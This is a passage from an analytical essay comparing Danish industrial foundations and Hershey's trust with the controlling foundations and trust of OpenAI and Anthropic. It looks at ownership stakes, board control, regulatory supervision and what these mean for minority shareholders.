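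Foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, which could mean that their owners give good managers time or that they tolerate bad ones. To tell the difference, a study would need to show whether foundations are slower than other owners to dismiss a chief executive after a company starts doing badly. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) examines turnover using Danish data from 2003 to 2012, but it starts from the idea that continuity is a sign of committed ownership.

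Novo Nordisk is also evidence for both sides. Its foundation dismissed a chief executive and most of the board within about six months, so it did little to shelter them. But it intervened only after a competitor had overtaken the company, and outside shareholders who were worried earlier could not have forced a change.

The evidence suggests that foundation control does not usually make a company less profitable, but does make outside shareholders more dependent on the foundation when something goes wrong. The average results are more reassuring for someone who owns shares in many such companies than for someone with a lot of money in one.

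### How far the record applies to AI companies

Many Danish foundations own all or most of the companies they control, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation's financial stake in Novo Nordisk is only slightly larger than the OpenAI Foundation's in OpenAI Group.

| Controller | Stake in the company | Power over the board | Its part of a $1 billion fall in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28% | 77% of the votes | $280 million |
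| Hershey's trust in 2002 | 31% | 77% of the votes | $310 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 22% | Appoints every director | $220 million |
| Anthropic's trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | Nothing |

The record of foundations with large stakes is a poor guide to how Anthropic's trust will treat shareholders, because the trust has no comparable stake. When Novo's foundation ignored the wishes of large investors, it stood to lose billions of dollars if it was wrong. Anthropic's founders, however, do have a lot of money in the company.

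The comparison with OpenAI could weaken if the Foundation sells ordinary shares to pay for its grants. Its stake would shrink while its control stayed the same, and Cremers and colleagues suspect that this change makes companies with unequal votes less valuable as they age. Novo's foundation cannot reduce its stake as far, because it may not sell its A shares, which make up 24% of the company's capital.

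Denmark also has a single government agency, the Danish Business Authority, that supervises its industrial foundations under a law written for them. The agency can demand information from a foundation and, in serious cases, remove members of its board. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's Foundation have many other duties and, like Fisher, may be running for office. However, the Danish agency's job is to enforce the law and each foundation's charter, not to defend minority shareholders, so Novo Nordisk's minority shareholders could not have expected it to save the company's old board.

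AI companies also need much more outside money. Novo Nordisk and Hershey were profitable and could pay for most of their growth themselves, so their controllers rarely had to ask investors for money. OpenAI Group will probably have to sell shares repeatedly, and new investors can refuse to buy if they think the Foundation treats shareholders badly. Hershey's shareholders never had this kind of influence. But it helps existing public shareholders only indirectly, because new investors could ask for special terms for themselves.

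The biggest difference between these companies and an AI company is the controller's purpose. Novo's foundation must support Novo Nordisk's business as one of its two aims, and Hershey's trust needs dividends and a high share price to fund its school. Both usually want the company to sell more of its products. OpenAI and Anthropic have missions that might require them to delay or abandon their most profitable product. No Danish study measures how a foundation behaves in that situation, because foundations that own breweries or drugmakers seldom face it.

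The closest older case is the dispute over jobs at Hershey, where a public official put a town's interests ahead of a higher share price. Outside shareholders lost the premium, and nobody compensated them. An AI company could put millions of people at risk, so a controller or supervisor would have a far stronger reason to accept such a loss, and shareholders would have a weaker moral case against it.
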